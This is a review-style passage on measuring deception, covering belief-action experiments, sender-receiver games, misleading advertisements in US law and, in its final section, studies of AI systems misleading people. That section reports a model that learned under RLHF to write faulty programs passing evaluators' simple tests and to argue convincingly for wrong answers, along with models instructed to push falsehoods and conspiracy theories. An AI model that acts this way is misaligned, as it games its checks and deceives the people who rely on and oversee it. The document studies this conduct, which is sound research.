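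In their game, though, very different beliefs could make the same action best. One of the two players did best by choosing green whenever they thought the partner was more than 40% likely to choose green, so green was the best choice whether they reported 45% or 95%. Nyarko and Schotter also calculated a mechanical belief for each player from the average of the partner's past choices. The mechanical and stated beliefs differed by about 25 percentage points on average, yet they implied the same best action in roughly 65% of cases. An observer who saw only the actions often could not have told which belief the player held.

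The students' choices matched the mechanical beliefs only about 55% of the time, so their stated beliefs did help predict what they would do. But in another repeated game, Rutström and Wilcox found that beliefs estimated from the opponent's past actions could predict choices better than stated beliefs. Asking for beliefs also changed how some of their participants played.

Practice with one simple game might explain why Nyarko and Schotter's students were more consistent. But in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), people played ten three-action games once each and still chose the best response to their stated beliefs in 67.2% of cases. An earlier paper, *Equilibrium Play and Best Response to (Stated) Beliefs in Constant Sum Games* (Rey-Biel, 2005), reports 73%, with 80 participants.

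The 2005 paper lists three differences from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's design. The two players' payoffs always added up to £12, so neither could sacrifice earnings to increase the total. Participants said how many of ten opponents would take each action, which many people find easier than giving a probability for one opponent. The payoffs were small whole numbers of pounds, which made the best response easier to calculate. Since Rey-Biel changed all three features at once, we can't tell from the comparison which mattered.

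Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, collected the rates from these three studies and four others (Danz, Fehr and Kübler; Hyndman and colleagues; Ivanov; Manski and Neri). The raw rates are hard to compare because a random choice matches the stated belief more often when there are two actions than when there are four. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving the share of choices that would have to follow the stated belief to produce the observed rate if the rest were random. With *k* actions, that share is (rate − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*).

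| Study | Actions | Best responses | Share following the stated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker | 3 | 52% | 28% |
| The same, with beliefs stated first | 3 | 59% | 39% |
| Danz, Fehr and Kübler | 3 | 63% | 45% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 3 | 66% | 49% |
| Hyndman and colleagues | 4 | 56% | 41% |
| Ivanov | 3 | 68% | 52% |
| Ivanov | 2 | 57% | 14% |
| Manski and Neri | 2 | 89% | 78% |
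| Nyarko and Schotter | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Rey-Biel, fixed total | 3 | 69% | 54% |
| Rey-Biel, varying total | 3 | 65% | 48% |

After the correction, Nyarko and Schotter's rate is no higher than Rey-Biel's, and in most of the studies around half of the choices seem to follow the stated belief. The fixed total can't explain much of why Rey-Biel's rate is higher than Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's, because the rate was still 65% in games without a fixed total.

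A choice that looks inconsistent with a player's stated beliefs could be sensible if the player wants something other than money, such as a fair split. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games* by measuring what people wanted. In each of eight games, 100 students in Nottingham first ranked every possible pair of payoffs, for themselves and the opponent, from best to worst. They then predicted how many of ten opponents would take each action. Both sets of answers were still on the screen when they chose their own action.

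Even so, only 54% of choices were best responses in terms of the player's own money. Using each player's own ranking of the outcomes instead raised the figure to 57% overall, and from 54% to 61% among players who disliked unequal payoffs. Taking preferences into account therefore helped only a little. A ranking leaves out how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, so a finer measure might explain a few more choices.

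### Beliefs that change within seconds

Wolff and Folli suspect that many people are inconsistent because they are unsure what they believe. Their explanation is the sampling model described earlier, in which each answer or action uses a fresh draw from a spread of possible probabilities. Suppose a choice has two options, and a fraction ε of the draws point to the wrong one. The answer and the action will agree if both draws are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

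(1 − ε)² + ε².

If each draw is wrong 20% of the time (ε = 0.2), the two agree only 68% of the time, so the person would look inconsistent on almost a third of occasions.

In the main experiment, 55 participants faced 24 tasks. In each task they chose one of four labelled boxes, and won €7 if a randomly selected participant in an earlier experiment had chosen a different box. Before choosing, they could see up to 360 of the earlier choices. Afterwards, they reported the probability that the other person had picked each box, for a chance of another €7 under the binarized rule. The two payments came from different tasks, so participants had no reason to hedge.

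The best response was the box with the lowest reported probability. When there was only one such box, people chose it, consistent with their report, 68.4% of the time. Surprisingly, showing them more of the earlier choices made no difference on average. Wolff and Folli argue that information makes people surer if it fits what they already think, and less sure if it contradicts it. When the report agreed with the displayed choices about which box was least popular, fitted estimates of consistency rose from about 74% with very little information to 81% with the most. When it disagreed, they fell from about 62% to 47%. The pattern remained when Wolff and Folli allowed for how much a wrong choice would cost.

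This split isn't a clean test, because it sorts people by the same report used to judge their consistency. When a later experiment asked for beliefs before showing the earlier choices, and sorted people by those answers instead, the pattern disappeared. Wolff and Folli simulated their model and found that it predicted almost no effect in this design, but they ran the simulation after seeing the result.

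A second experiment provides better evidence for the model. Fifty-eight participants reported their beliefs, waited seven seconds and reported them again, with no new information. Thirty changed their minds about which box was least likely, and did so in at least three of the six rounds. When asked the second time, participants were told that the researchers were interested in whether estimates change over time, which may have encouraged some to give a new answer. That wouldn't easily explain why people whose choice had matched their first report were about 20 percentage points less likely to change that report.

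When Wolff and Folli asked people directly how sure they were of their reported probabilities, those who felt surer than usual were more likely to act on them, but only by about four percentage points for a typical increase in certainty. That analysis excludes 30 of the 110 participants because, in at least half of the rounds, they picked the box they rated most likely to lose. The researchers had set this rule in advance but had not expected it to exclude so many people. Some participants may have misunderstood the game.

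### What the disagreement means for a deception score

**The report may be wrong.** People may know what they believe and act on it, but misstate it. If so, a score based on actions is safer, subject to the problem of thresholds. However, the best-documented error in reports, the pull towards the centre, explains little of the inconsistency in these games. If Wolff and Folli's participants shaded all four probabilities towards 25% by the same fraction, the lowest would still be the lowest, so the best response would not change. Shading matters more when a threshold is far from the centre. Suppose a buyer makes an offer only if their belief that the basement stays dry is above 0.8. With a belief of 0.9 and a λ of 0.7, they report 0.78 but make the offer, and the researcher wrongly concludes that they acted against their belief.

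People might also choose first and then state a belief that justifies the choice. For example, a buyer who has already signed might insist that the basement is dry. Such statements would match people's choices but reveal little about what they believed beforehand. Nyarko and Schotter discuss this possibility, which a referee suggested. Their data count against one version of it, in which players secretly respond to the average of their partner's past choices, but can't exclude others.

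**The choice may be noisy.** People may state their beliefs correctly but make mistakes when they act. Mistakes seem to be more common when they cost little. In Rey-Biel's 2005 experiment, participants lost an average of about 30 pence per game by departing from their best responses, whereas the worst possible choices would have cost them about £3. Alempaki and colleagues also found that costly errors were rarer. But noise can't be the whole explanation, since Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker still rejected the hypothesis that actions and stated beliefs were consistent after allowing for it. Friedman (2019) found randomness in stated beliefs as well as actions, as Wolff and Folli's seven-second test would suggest.

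Random mistakes in what people choose shrink a score based on their actions. Suppose that, given their beliefs, 30% of buyers should visit after talking to an honest seller and 60% after talking to a dishonest one, but a fifth of buyers mistakenly do the opposite. Then 38% and 56% will visit, a gap of 18 percentage points instead of 30. Random errors in people's answers about their beliefs do less harm because they tend to cancel out in the average over many listeners, though they make the score for any one listener unreliable.

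Noise in beliefs can make actions more informative. Suppose buyers visit if they think the chance of a quiet street is above 50%, and each buyer's belief is drawn uniformly from within 0.2 of a central value. Moving the centre from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the share who visit from 47.5% to 52.5%. Moving it from 0.55 to 0.95 raises the share from 62.5% to 100%, as long as every draw around 0.95 is above the threshold. The seller who misled buyers more now has the larger effect on visits, unlike when every buyer had a precise belief. The researcher needs a large group to see this, because each buyer still either visits or doesn't.

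**People may not form a belief until someone asks for it.** Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's participants seemed to think about their opponent mainly when answering questions about the opponent. A longer version of Rey-Biel's 2005 paper also hints at this. In the game's equilibrium, each player's action is the best response to the other's. Of the 163 choices that departed from equilibrium, 98 were best responses for a player who thought the opponent equally likely to take any action. Yet participants stated roughly equal chances in only 47 of 800 reports. This is only suggestive, because the same actions can also be best responses to some uneven beliefs.

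If buyers decide in this way, a score based on answers measures what they conclude when a researcher makes them think about the basement. The extra thought can make the score too low, as paying people to be accurate can. The score can also be too high if a buyer remembers the seller's remark about the basement only when asked and would have bought the house for its kitchen anyway. A score based on actions measures the seller's effect on the purchase, but it can't show whether that effect came from a false belief or from charm or impatience.

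Asking people for their beliefs doesn't seem to make them act on those beliefs. In Rey-Biel's 2005 experiment, people chose much the same actions whether they stated their beliefs before or after choosing. Alempaki and colleagues found no overall difference in the actions chosen between their students and others who played the same games without the ranking and prediction tasks. The stated beliefs may therefore reflect reasoning that people didn't use when they chose.

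### Beliefs and investments

People's choices may reflect their stated beliefs only weakly, even when their own savings are at stake. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2021), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, matched survey answers from clients of the investment company Vanguard to the clients' holdings. Those who expected the stock market to return one percentage point more over the next year held only about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

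The standard formula for dividing a portfolio between stocks and a safe asset sets the fraction in stocks equal to their expected extra return divided by the product of the investor's risk aversion and the variance of returns. With a risk aversion of 4 and a yearly volatility of 20%, one more percentage point of expected return should raise the fraction in stocks by 1/(4 × 0.04), or about 6 percentage points. This benchmark depends on both assumptions, but risk aversion would have to be about nine times as high to reduce it to 0.7 points. Part of the gap probably comes from errors in the survey answers, which make any relationship look weaker than it is. The link between beliefs and stock holdings was stronger among clients who were more confident in their beliefs and who paid more attention to their accounts.

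Changes in clients' beliefs did not predict when they would trade, but the changes helped predict whether those who traded bought or sold, and how much. A false belief can therefore have no visible effect until its holder has another reason to act. For example, a buyer who leaves a viewing convinced that the basement stays dry may not act on that belief until their lease ends in the spring. A researcher who measured only the buyer's actions before then would record that the seller had no effect.

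## Experiments and consumer surveys on people misled by other people

In the simplest experiments on deception, which economists call sender-receiver games, listeners have to act as soon as they hear a message, and the researcher knows which action is best for them. The sender (the speaker) knows something that the receiver (the listener) doesn't, and the receiver's choice determines what both earn. The sender has a reason to mislead if they would profit from a choice that is bad for the receiver.

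In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), Uri Gneezy reduced the game to two options. Option A always paid the receiver more and option B always paid the sender more, but only the sender could see the amounts. The sender either told the receiver truthfully that A would earn the receiver more or falsely that B would. The receiver then picked an option and never found out what the other one would have paid.

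About 78% of Gneezy's receivers picked the option the message recommended, roughly the rate senders had predicted. Senders lied more when they had more to gain, and less when the lie would cost the receiver more. *Deception through telling the truth?!* (Sutter, 2007), the working paper behind a 2009 article of the same name, repeated the three versions of the game with 285 pairs of people in Germany. The amounts below are in dollars for Gneezy and euros for Sutter.

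| Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B | False messages, Gneezy | False messages, Sutter | Receivers who followed the message, Sutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 36% | 44% | 67% |
| 1 | 10 | 17% | 35% | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 52% | 59% | 74% |

### Telling the truth to someone who won't believe it

Sutter also asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. Nearly all who lied expected the receiver to believe them. But many who told the truth expected the receiver to do the opposite of what the message recommended, which would earn the sender more. These senders made up 25%, 28% and 32% of all senders in the three versions. Sutter calls them "sophisticated truth-tellers" and argues that they were trying to deceive too. Counting them with the liars raises the share of would-be deceivers in the high-stakes version from 59% to almost 90%.

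Their answers alone don't prove that they meant to deceive. A sender might tell the truth on principle while expecting not to be believed, or might send the message first and then predict the outcome they hoped for. To check, Sutter had another 68 teams of two or three people play the sender and filmed their discussions. Of the 52 teams that told the truth, 37 expected the receiving team to choose B. In 34 of those 37 discussions, someone explicitly argued that the truth would earn the team more because the receivers wouldn't believe it. This is unusually direct evidence of intent, but it comes from teams, and people playing alone may have had other reasons.

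Most of these attempts would have failed when people played alone, because 72% of individual receivers followed the message. The high-stakes version shows why researchers have to measure the sender's honesty and the receiver's error separately. If receivers follow true and false messages equally often, which is plausible because they can't tell them apart, 100 pairs would divide up roughly like this:

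| | Receiver follows the message | Receiver does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| False message | 44 get the worse option | 15 get the better option |
| True message | 30 get the better option | 11 get the worse option |

A count of lies would include the 15 receivers whom the lie didn't harm and miss the 11 who chose badly after hearing the truth. A count of bad choices wouldn't identify the dishonest senders either, because about 32 of the 100 senders told the truth hoping the receiver wouldn't believe it, and about 24 of them would have helped the receiver by mistake.

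Receivers who followed the message weren't necessarily gullible. Across Sutter's three versions, 54% of the messages were true, so a receiver who didn't know which version they were playing had slightly better odds following the message than doing the opposite. A receiver who gave the message a 54% chance of being true should have made the same choice as one who was certain of it. Sutter asked senders but not receivers for their expectations, so we can't tell from the experiment how firmly receivers believed the message.

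*Do Liars Believe?* describes a similar game in which the researchers did elicit beliefs. When the facts were unfavourable, 60% of senders chose to say they were favourable, and 67% of receivers invested after a favourable message. Receivers' stated beliefs, combined with their concern for other people's earnings, could explain how much they invested, but their attitudes to risk could not. Someone who invests partly to be kind to the sender may therefore look more deceived than they are.

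### What people infer from silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) lets senders stay silent, whereas senders in the games above must send a message. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more the closer their guess is to the true number, while senders earn more the higher the guess, whatever the number is.

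In theory, the sender can't hide anything. A sender with a 5 will reveal it, so silence means the number is at most 4. The numbers from 1 to 4 average 2.5, so a sender with a 4 will do better by revealing it too. The same reasoning then applies to a 3 and a 2, until only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by speaking. A receiver who follows this reasoning should conclude from silence that the number is 1.

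The payments, in points, are

receiver: 110 − 20|*s* − *g*|^1.4,  sender: 110 − 20|5 − *g*|^1.4,

where *s* is the secret number and *g* is the guess. Suppose the number is 1 and the sender stays silent. A receiver who guesses 2 instead of 1 loses 20 points, while the sender gains about 46. A fairly small error by the receiver is therefore enough to make silence very profitable.

Jin and colleagues found that senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and on average their expectations were accurate. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence, in both their guesses and their stated beliefs. This is direct evidence that people can mislead by omission. Because the stated beliefs were also wrong, it is unlikely that receivers understood the silence but guessed carelessly.

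The possible size of the error depends on what senders hide. If they withheld every 1 and 2 and revealed everything else, the hidden numbers would average 1.5. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers, which is twice the correct guess. A receiver who was not suspicious enough might guess 2. That is still closer to the truth than their starting expectation of 3, so they count as misled only against a stricter baseline, such as full disclosure.

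Receivers made this error when they didn't get repeated feedback about the numbers that senders had hidden. Most home buyers also get very little such feedback, because they buy only a few homes in a lifetime and never find out what sellers didn't disclose about the homes they didn't buy.

### Misleading with true statements

Rogers and colleagues tested the effect of true but misleading statements (palters) in a face-to-face negotiation. Eighty students played sellers of a piece of land that would be worth far more to a commercial developer than to a residential one. The researchers' assistant played the buyer, who always planned to build commercially. The instructions prompted sellers to ask about the buyer's plans. The assistant told some sellers the truth, lied to others that the project was residential, and paltered to the rest, starting with "We have only ever developed residential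 property before."

After the negotiation, sellers stated the lowest price they would accept and said what they thought the buyer planned to do with the land. They earned a bonus of 50 cents for every million dollars of the sale price above $38 million.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest acceptable price |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million |
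| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million |

The palter and the lie did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or prices. The assistant always offered $60 million and the sale price was halfway between the two figures, so the palter cost the average seller about $1.80 of their bonus compared with the truth.

The experiment had no group in which the buyer avoided the question entirely. Sellers already knew that the buyer ran a residential development firm, so many of them might have expected houses anyway. The gap between 92% and 8% therefore shows how much less accurate sellers' beliefs were after a palter than after an honest answer, but not whether the palter did more harm than no answer would have. The assistants also knew which answer they were giving, so their manner could have influenced the sellers.

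Before learning the truth, sellers in all three groups trusted the buyer about equally and were about equally willing to negotiate with the buyer again. A researcher who had asked them only whether the buyer seemed trustworthy would have found no sign of deception. Once they knew the buyer's real plans, sellers who had heard either the palter or the lie trusted the buyer much less.

Harvard investigators concluded that one of the paper's authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other work, which Gino denies, so it is important to know who collected these data. According to *Living #49*, from the Many Co-Authors project, in which Gino's co-authors describe the origin of the data in their joint papers, three of the other four authors say that Gino was not involved in collecting the data for this experiment, and the fourth doesn't know. An independent replication would still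 be valuable, particularly because each group had fewer than 30 sellers.

Speakers seem to prefer paltering to lying outright. In another of Rogers and colleagues' experiments, 550 people imagined selling a used car with a history of breakdowns. They could either admit to the breakdowns, for a 30% chance of a $1 bonus, or mislead the buyer. For some, the misleading option was an outright lie with an 80% chance of the bonus, and 55% chose it. For others, it was a palter with only a 60% chance, and 71% chose it. *Deceptive Communication* also found that senders would rather evade the truth than lie directly, especially if they could do so by telling part of the truth, and that the exact wording of the deception strongly affected what receivers did. A study that lets speakers choose only between the truth and a flat lie may therefore underestimate how often they would mislead people outside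 the laboratory.

### How courts measure misleading advertisements

Lawyers face the same problem when a competitor complains that a literally true advertisement misleads consumers. In the United States, competitors can sue under a federal law called the Lanham Act. They have to show what consumers thought of the advertisement, and they usually rely on a survey designed as an experiment. They usually don't need this evidence if the advertisement is literally false.

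Suppose an advertisement for waterproof paint says "We painted 1,000 basements and 96% stayed dry." The claim is true, but the company ran the test in August. A researcher recruits 800 people who might buy such a paint and shows half of them the advertisement and the other half a control version that is identical except that it says "stayed dry in August". The researcher then asks everyone whether the advertisement says or suggests that the paint keeps basements dry all year.

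If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second say that it does, the researcher attributes the difference to the missing words:

30% − 12% = 18%.

The 12% may have skimmed the text, guessed, or assumed that any paint on sale must work all year. Subtracting their share removes mistakes that the missing words didn't cause. Lawyers call the result "net deception".

The 18% is the share of people whom the original wording caused to make the mistake minus the share whom it prevented from making it. If a few people misread the control version but would have understood the original, the original must have misled slightly more than 18%. The figure is also subject to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 24% for 400 people in each group. With 100 in each, the interval would be about 7% to 29%.

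**Leading questions.** An open question, such as "What does this advertisement tell you about the paint?", doesn't suggest an answer, but people may not mention everything they took from the advertisement. A direct question about the time of year picks up more of those impressions and may also create some. The control group solves part of this problem. If a tenth of the people in each group said yes to any question, the figures would become 37% and 21%, and the difference would still be about 16 percentage points. But a leading question can also affect the two groups differently. Someone who never thought about the seasons might look back at the original advertisement and decide that it does seem to promise a dry basement all year. Someone in the control group would see the word "August" and not draw that conclusion. The question would then inflate the difference, and subtracting the control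 group's figure wouldn't correct it. Researchers therefore often ask open questions first and offer "don't know" as an answer to the direct ones.

Shari Diamond's guide to survey research, which American federal judges use, recommends a control that shares as many features as possible with the challenged advertisement, except the one in dispute. This is the problem of choosing a baseline again, and the two sides can easily disagree about which control fits because their lawyers want different results. The competitor might want a control that says "We have not tested this paint in wet weather". If only 5% misread that version, net deception rises to 25%. The paint company might prefer to show the control group the original advertisement without the sentence about the test. If the picture of a cheerful family in a dry basement still leads 22% to expect year-round protection, net deception falls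 to 8%.

No fixed percentage makes an advertisement misleading. In two cases about antacids, the same federal appeals court found 7.5% too low in 1994 and accepted 15% in 2002. Courts often treat a net figure of 15% or 20% as enough and are sceptical of anything below 10%. The paint company's 18% would probably be enough, but its confidence interval includes figures a court might reject.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US government's consumer protection agency, can find an advertisement deceptive without showing that it misled anyone. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, it is enough that a claim is likely to mislead a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers. The FTC can decide for itself what an advertisement claims if the meaning is reasonably clear, and usually needs a survey or other outside evidence only for subtler implications.

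The FTC's requirement that a misleading claim be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do, also applies when competitors sue. In 2000, an appeals court overturned a verdict that Pizza Hut had won against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court agreed that some of Papa John's other advertisements had made the slogan misleading, but found that Pizza Hut had not shown that this affected anyone's choice of pizza.

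Even a well-designed advertising survey may not measure beliefs. Researchers usually ask what the advertisement says or suggests, and a person can see that a paint advertisement promises a dry basement all year without believing it. For inflated claims that everyone discounts, what people think the advertisement says could be very different from what they believe. To measure belief, the researcher would have to ask how likely the paint is to keep a basement dry through the spring.

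### Conversations and degrees of belief

In all of these designs, the researcher knows the truth, and the better ones also include a comparison group that received a different message, so it is fairly safe to conclude that the message caused the difference in mistakes. This is harder with a long conversation, because the researcher can't change one sentence and keep everything else the same. If the seller of a house admits that the basement floods, the buyer may ask about insurance and haggle over the price, whereas a buyer who is told it is dry may move on to the kitchen. By the end, the two buyers have heard different things about many subjects. Randomly assigning sellers honest or misleading instructions still gives a fair comparison, but it measures the effect of the whole strategy and can't show which remark misled the buyer.

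Listeners in a conversation can also protect themselves by asking questions. A persistent land seller could have replied, "But what are you planning to build here?" Gneezy's receivers couldn't ask the sender anything, and people in an advertising survey can't question the paint company. A palter that works in a single exchange could fail after two more questions, or the speaker could answer them with a lie they would otherwise have avoided.

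Most of these designs also sort listeners into a few categories, which hide differences in belief just as yes-or-no choices do. Rogers and colleagues asked sellers how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 7, but compared the groups' beliefs only by the category chosen. If the average seller gave commercial development a probability of 0.40 after the palter and 0.05 after the lie, almost everyone in both groups could have picked the wrong category. The difference would matter if a neighbour then mentioned seeing the buyer's architect measuring the site for a shopping centre, because the sellers who had heard the palter would change their minds much more easily.

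## Experiments on people misled or persuaded by AI systems

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that a language model can learn to mislead people without anyone instructing it to. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common training stage that rewards a model for answers people approve of. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide whether the model was right. In another task, the model wrote a program and students had ten minutes to check it.

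Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the model's answers. The last column of the table covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewarded for convincing arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, rewarded for matching users' general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
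| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The students typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program. Training rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available, and the model learned to write faulty programs that also passed the students' tests.

Evaluators also stated how confident they were, but the payments encouraged them to exaggerate. For programs, a fully confident judgment earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong. A judgment with 75% confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if wrong, and an answer of 50% always earned $2. An evaluator who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty and $2 from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted the payments to discourage answers of 50%. The resulting confidence ratings are less reliable than the approval rates, and the researchers warn against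 treating the ratings as true probabilities.

This experiment compares each trained model with the same model before training. It shows that training made the model's wrong answers more convincing, but not whether evaluators would have done better with the passage alone. The models were also small by current standards. Researchers have since tested much stronger models, often instructed to persuade, and have measured people's answers to factual questions, their ratings of belief and their actions.

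### Answers that can be checked

When a question has a known answer, the researcher can see whether a listener ends up with the wrong answer. It is harder to tell whether the speaker caused the error, because some people would have answered wrongly anyway.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some took the quiz alone. The rest chatted with another participant or with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for.

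| Persuader | Followed when arguing for the right answer | Followed when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

The gap between the columns could appear even if people were bad at spotting lies, because someone who already knows the answer will seem to follow an honest persuader and resist a dishonest one without reading either. If 70% of people would answer a question correctly on their own, a persuader who said nothing would score 70% in the first column and 30% in the second.

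Comparing accuracy is safer. With only two options, following a dishonest persuader means answering wrongly, so people working with Claude were right 88.6% of the time when it argued for the truth and 54.3% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. The difference was 34 percentage points for Claude and 20 for human persuaders. Because the answer each persuader defended was chosen at random, these differences measure how much the persuader's honesty affected accuracy. Dividing each difference into help and harm requires a comparison with the people who took the quiz alone. Liu and colleagues found that, compared with that group, Claude made people more accurate when it was truthful and less accurate when it was deceptive.

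A model can also mislead people by explaining a wrong answer that it gave by mistake. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high school graduates eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with a model's answer to each. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, and participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

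| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Arguments in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

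The last column is what Palod and colleagues call "false trust". They conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations increase it, but by their own formula the group that saw no explanation did worst. Their more direct evidence is that people accepted slightly more wrong answers when they saw arguments in favour and fewer when they saw both sides. But each of those percentages comes from only about 100 judgments, so chance could easily explain differences of 4 or 7 points. The rise in right answers accepted, from 60% to 75% with the full reasoning, is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

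The participants' opinions of the explanations did not reliably indicate whether the explanations had helped. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers and judged 56% of them correctly, compared with 36% accepted and 67% judged correctly when they found it unhelpful.

### Advisers who are always wrong

In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude became less persuasive as the questions went on, while human persuaders did not. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser.

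Students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The average student got about half right. The students then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model was right every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In every group, it agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice, so students couldn't judge it by how often it took their side. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the student about a question they had been unsure of, and it was right for about half of the students.

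Jones and colleagues recorded whether students changed their answer and how far their confidence moved. They treat zero confidence as having no preference between the two options. A student with confidence *c* in one answer therefore gives the other answer a probability of

(1 − *c*)/2,

which serves as the chance that the student would have switched anyway. For the fifth question it averaged 40%. On the same reading, their measure of confidence change is a change in probability, so 48 points means that the student's belief in the adviser's answer rose by 0.48.

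The first experiment told students the correct answer after each conversation and the second did not. These are the results for the fifth question.

| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Switched, with feedback | Confidence change, with feedback | Switched, without feedback | Confidence change, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | +48 | 90% | +46 |
| Right half the time | 80% | +30 | 88% | +43 |
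| Always wrong | 61% | +19 | 89% | +45 |

Students who received feedback trusted the bad adviser less, though most still switched to its answer after watching it get four answers in a row wrong. Students without feedback relied on the always-wrong adviser as much as the always-right one, even though they rated it as incorrect more often (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale).

These high rates of switching did not make the students much less accurate. In the experiment with feedback, they adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question 79% of the time, yet their accuracy on it fell only from 51% to 47%. The adviser was right about half the time, so it corrected almost as many errors as it caused. Measuring only how many students changed their answers would have shown that the adviser had a large influence, but not whether it made them less accurate.

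The third experiment removed that ambiguity. The final question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer, so every switch was an error, and fewer than 3% of students would have switched by chance. Some students had a conversation, while others saw only a one-line hint naming the supposedly correct answer.

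| Adviser's earlier record | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, without feedback | Hint, with feedback | Hint, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, 48% of the students who had talked to a consistently wrong adviser gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The figure for the always-right adviser was 38%, and the difference could be due to chance. The effect of conversation is much clearer. Across all the groups, 42% of students switched after a conversation and 17% after a hint. Feedback also made an adviser with a good record more likely to mislead students. The adviser that misled the most students had been right four times before it argued for a falsehood.

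A fourth experiment, in which everyone got feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all five conversations, people ended up with the answer GPT-5 argued for 83% of the time and the answer a human argued for 65% of the time. On the final question, human advisers succeeded in 65% of cases when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. Arguing for a falsehood seemed to reduce the humans' success more than the model's, but the experiment was too small to establish that difference.

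Students in the first experiment noticed that the always-wrong adviser was usually wrong, but they rated honest mistakes and deliberate instructions to mislead as about equally likely explanations. The model had been following instructions to mislead, so people who can tell that they have been misled may still be unable to tell whether anyone intended it.

### Ratings of belief

People's beliefs can change without changing their quiz answers or other choices. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured belief on a scale instead. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate a one-sentence version of it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Only people who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part, so every participant's rating could rise or fall. A model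 then argued for or against the theory in a text conversation, and participants rated the theory again.

| Model | Change when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
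| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The table omits OpenAI's GPT-5.2 because it rarely followed its instructions. When asked to promote a theory, it usually argued against it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

Unlike many ratings of opinion, most of these can be compared with the truth, because an automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true. In the first study the average rating began at 55, and for a false theory a rise of 13.6 points is a deception score of about +0.14. That average combines many small changes with a few large ones. When the model promoted the theory, 7% of participants moved at least 40 points towards it, compared with 16% who moved that far away when the model argued against it. The model therefore seems to have persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth in it, but few that it was true.

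The experiment lacked a control group that received no persuasion. Costello and colleagues point to similar earlier experiments in which people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their ratings. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, though a hint about a study's purpose usually has only a small effect.

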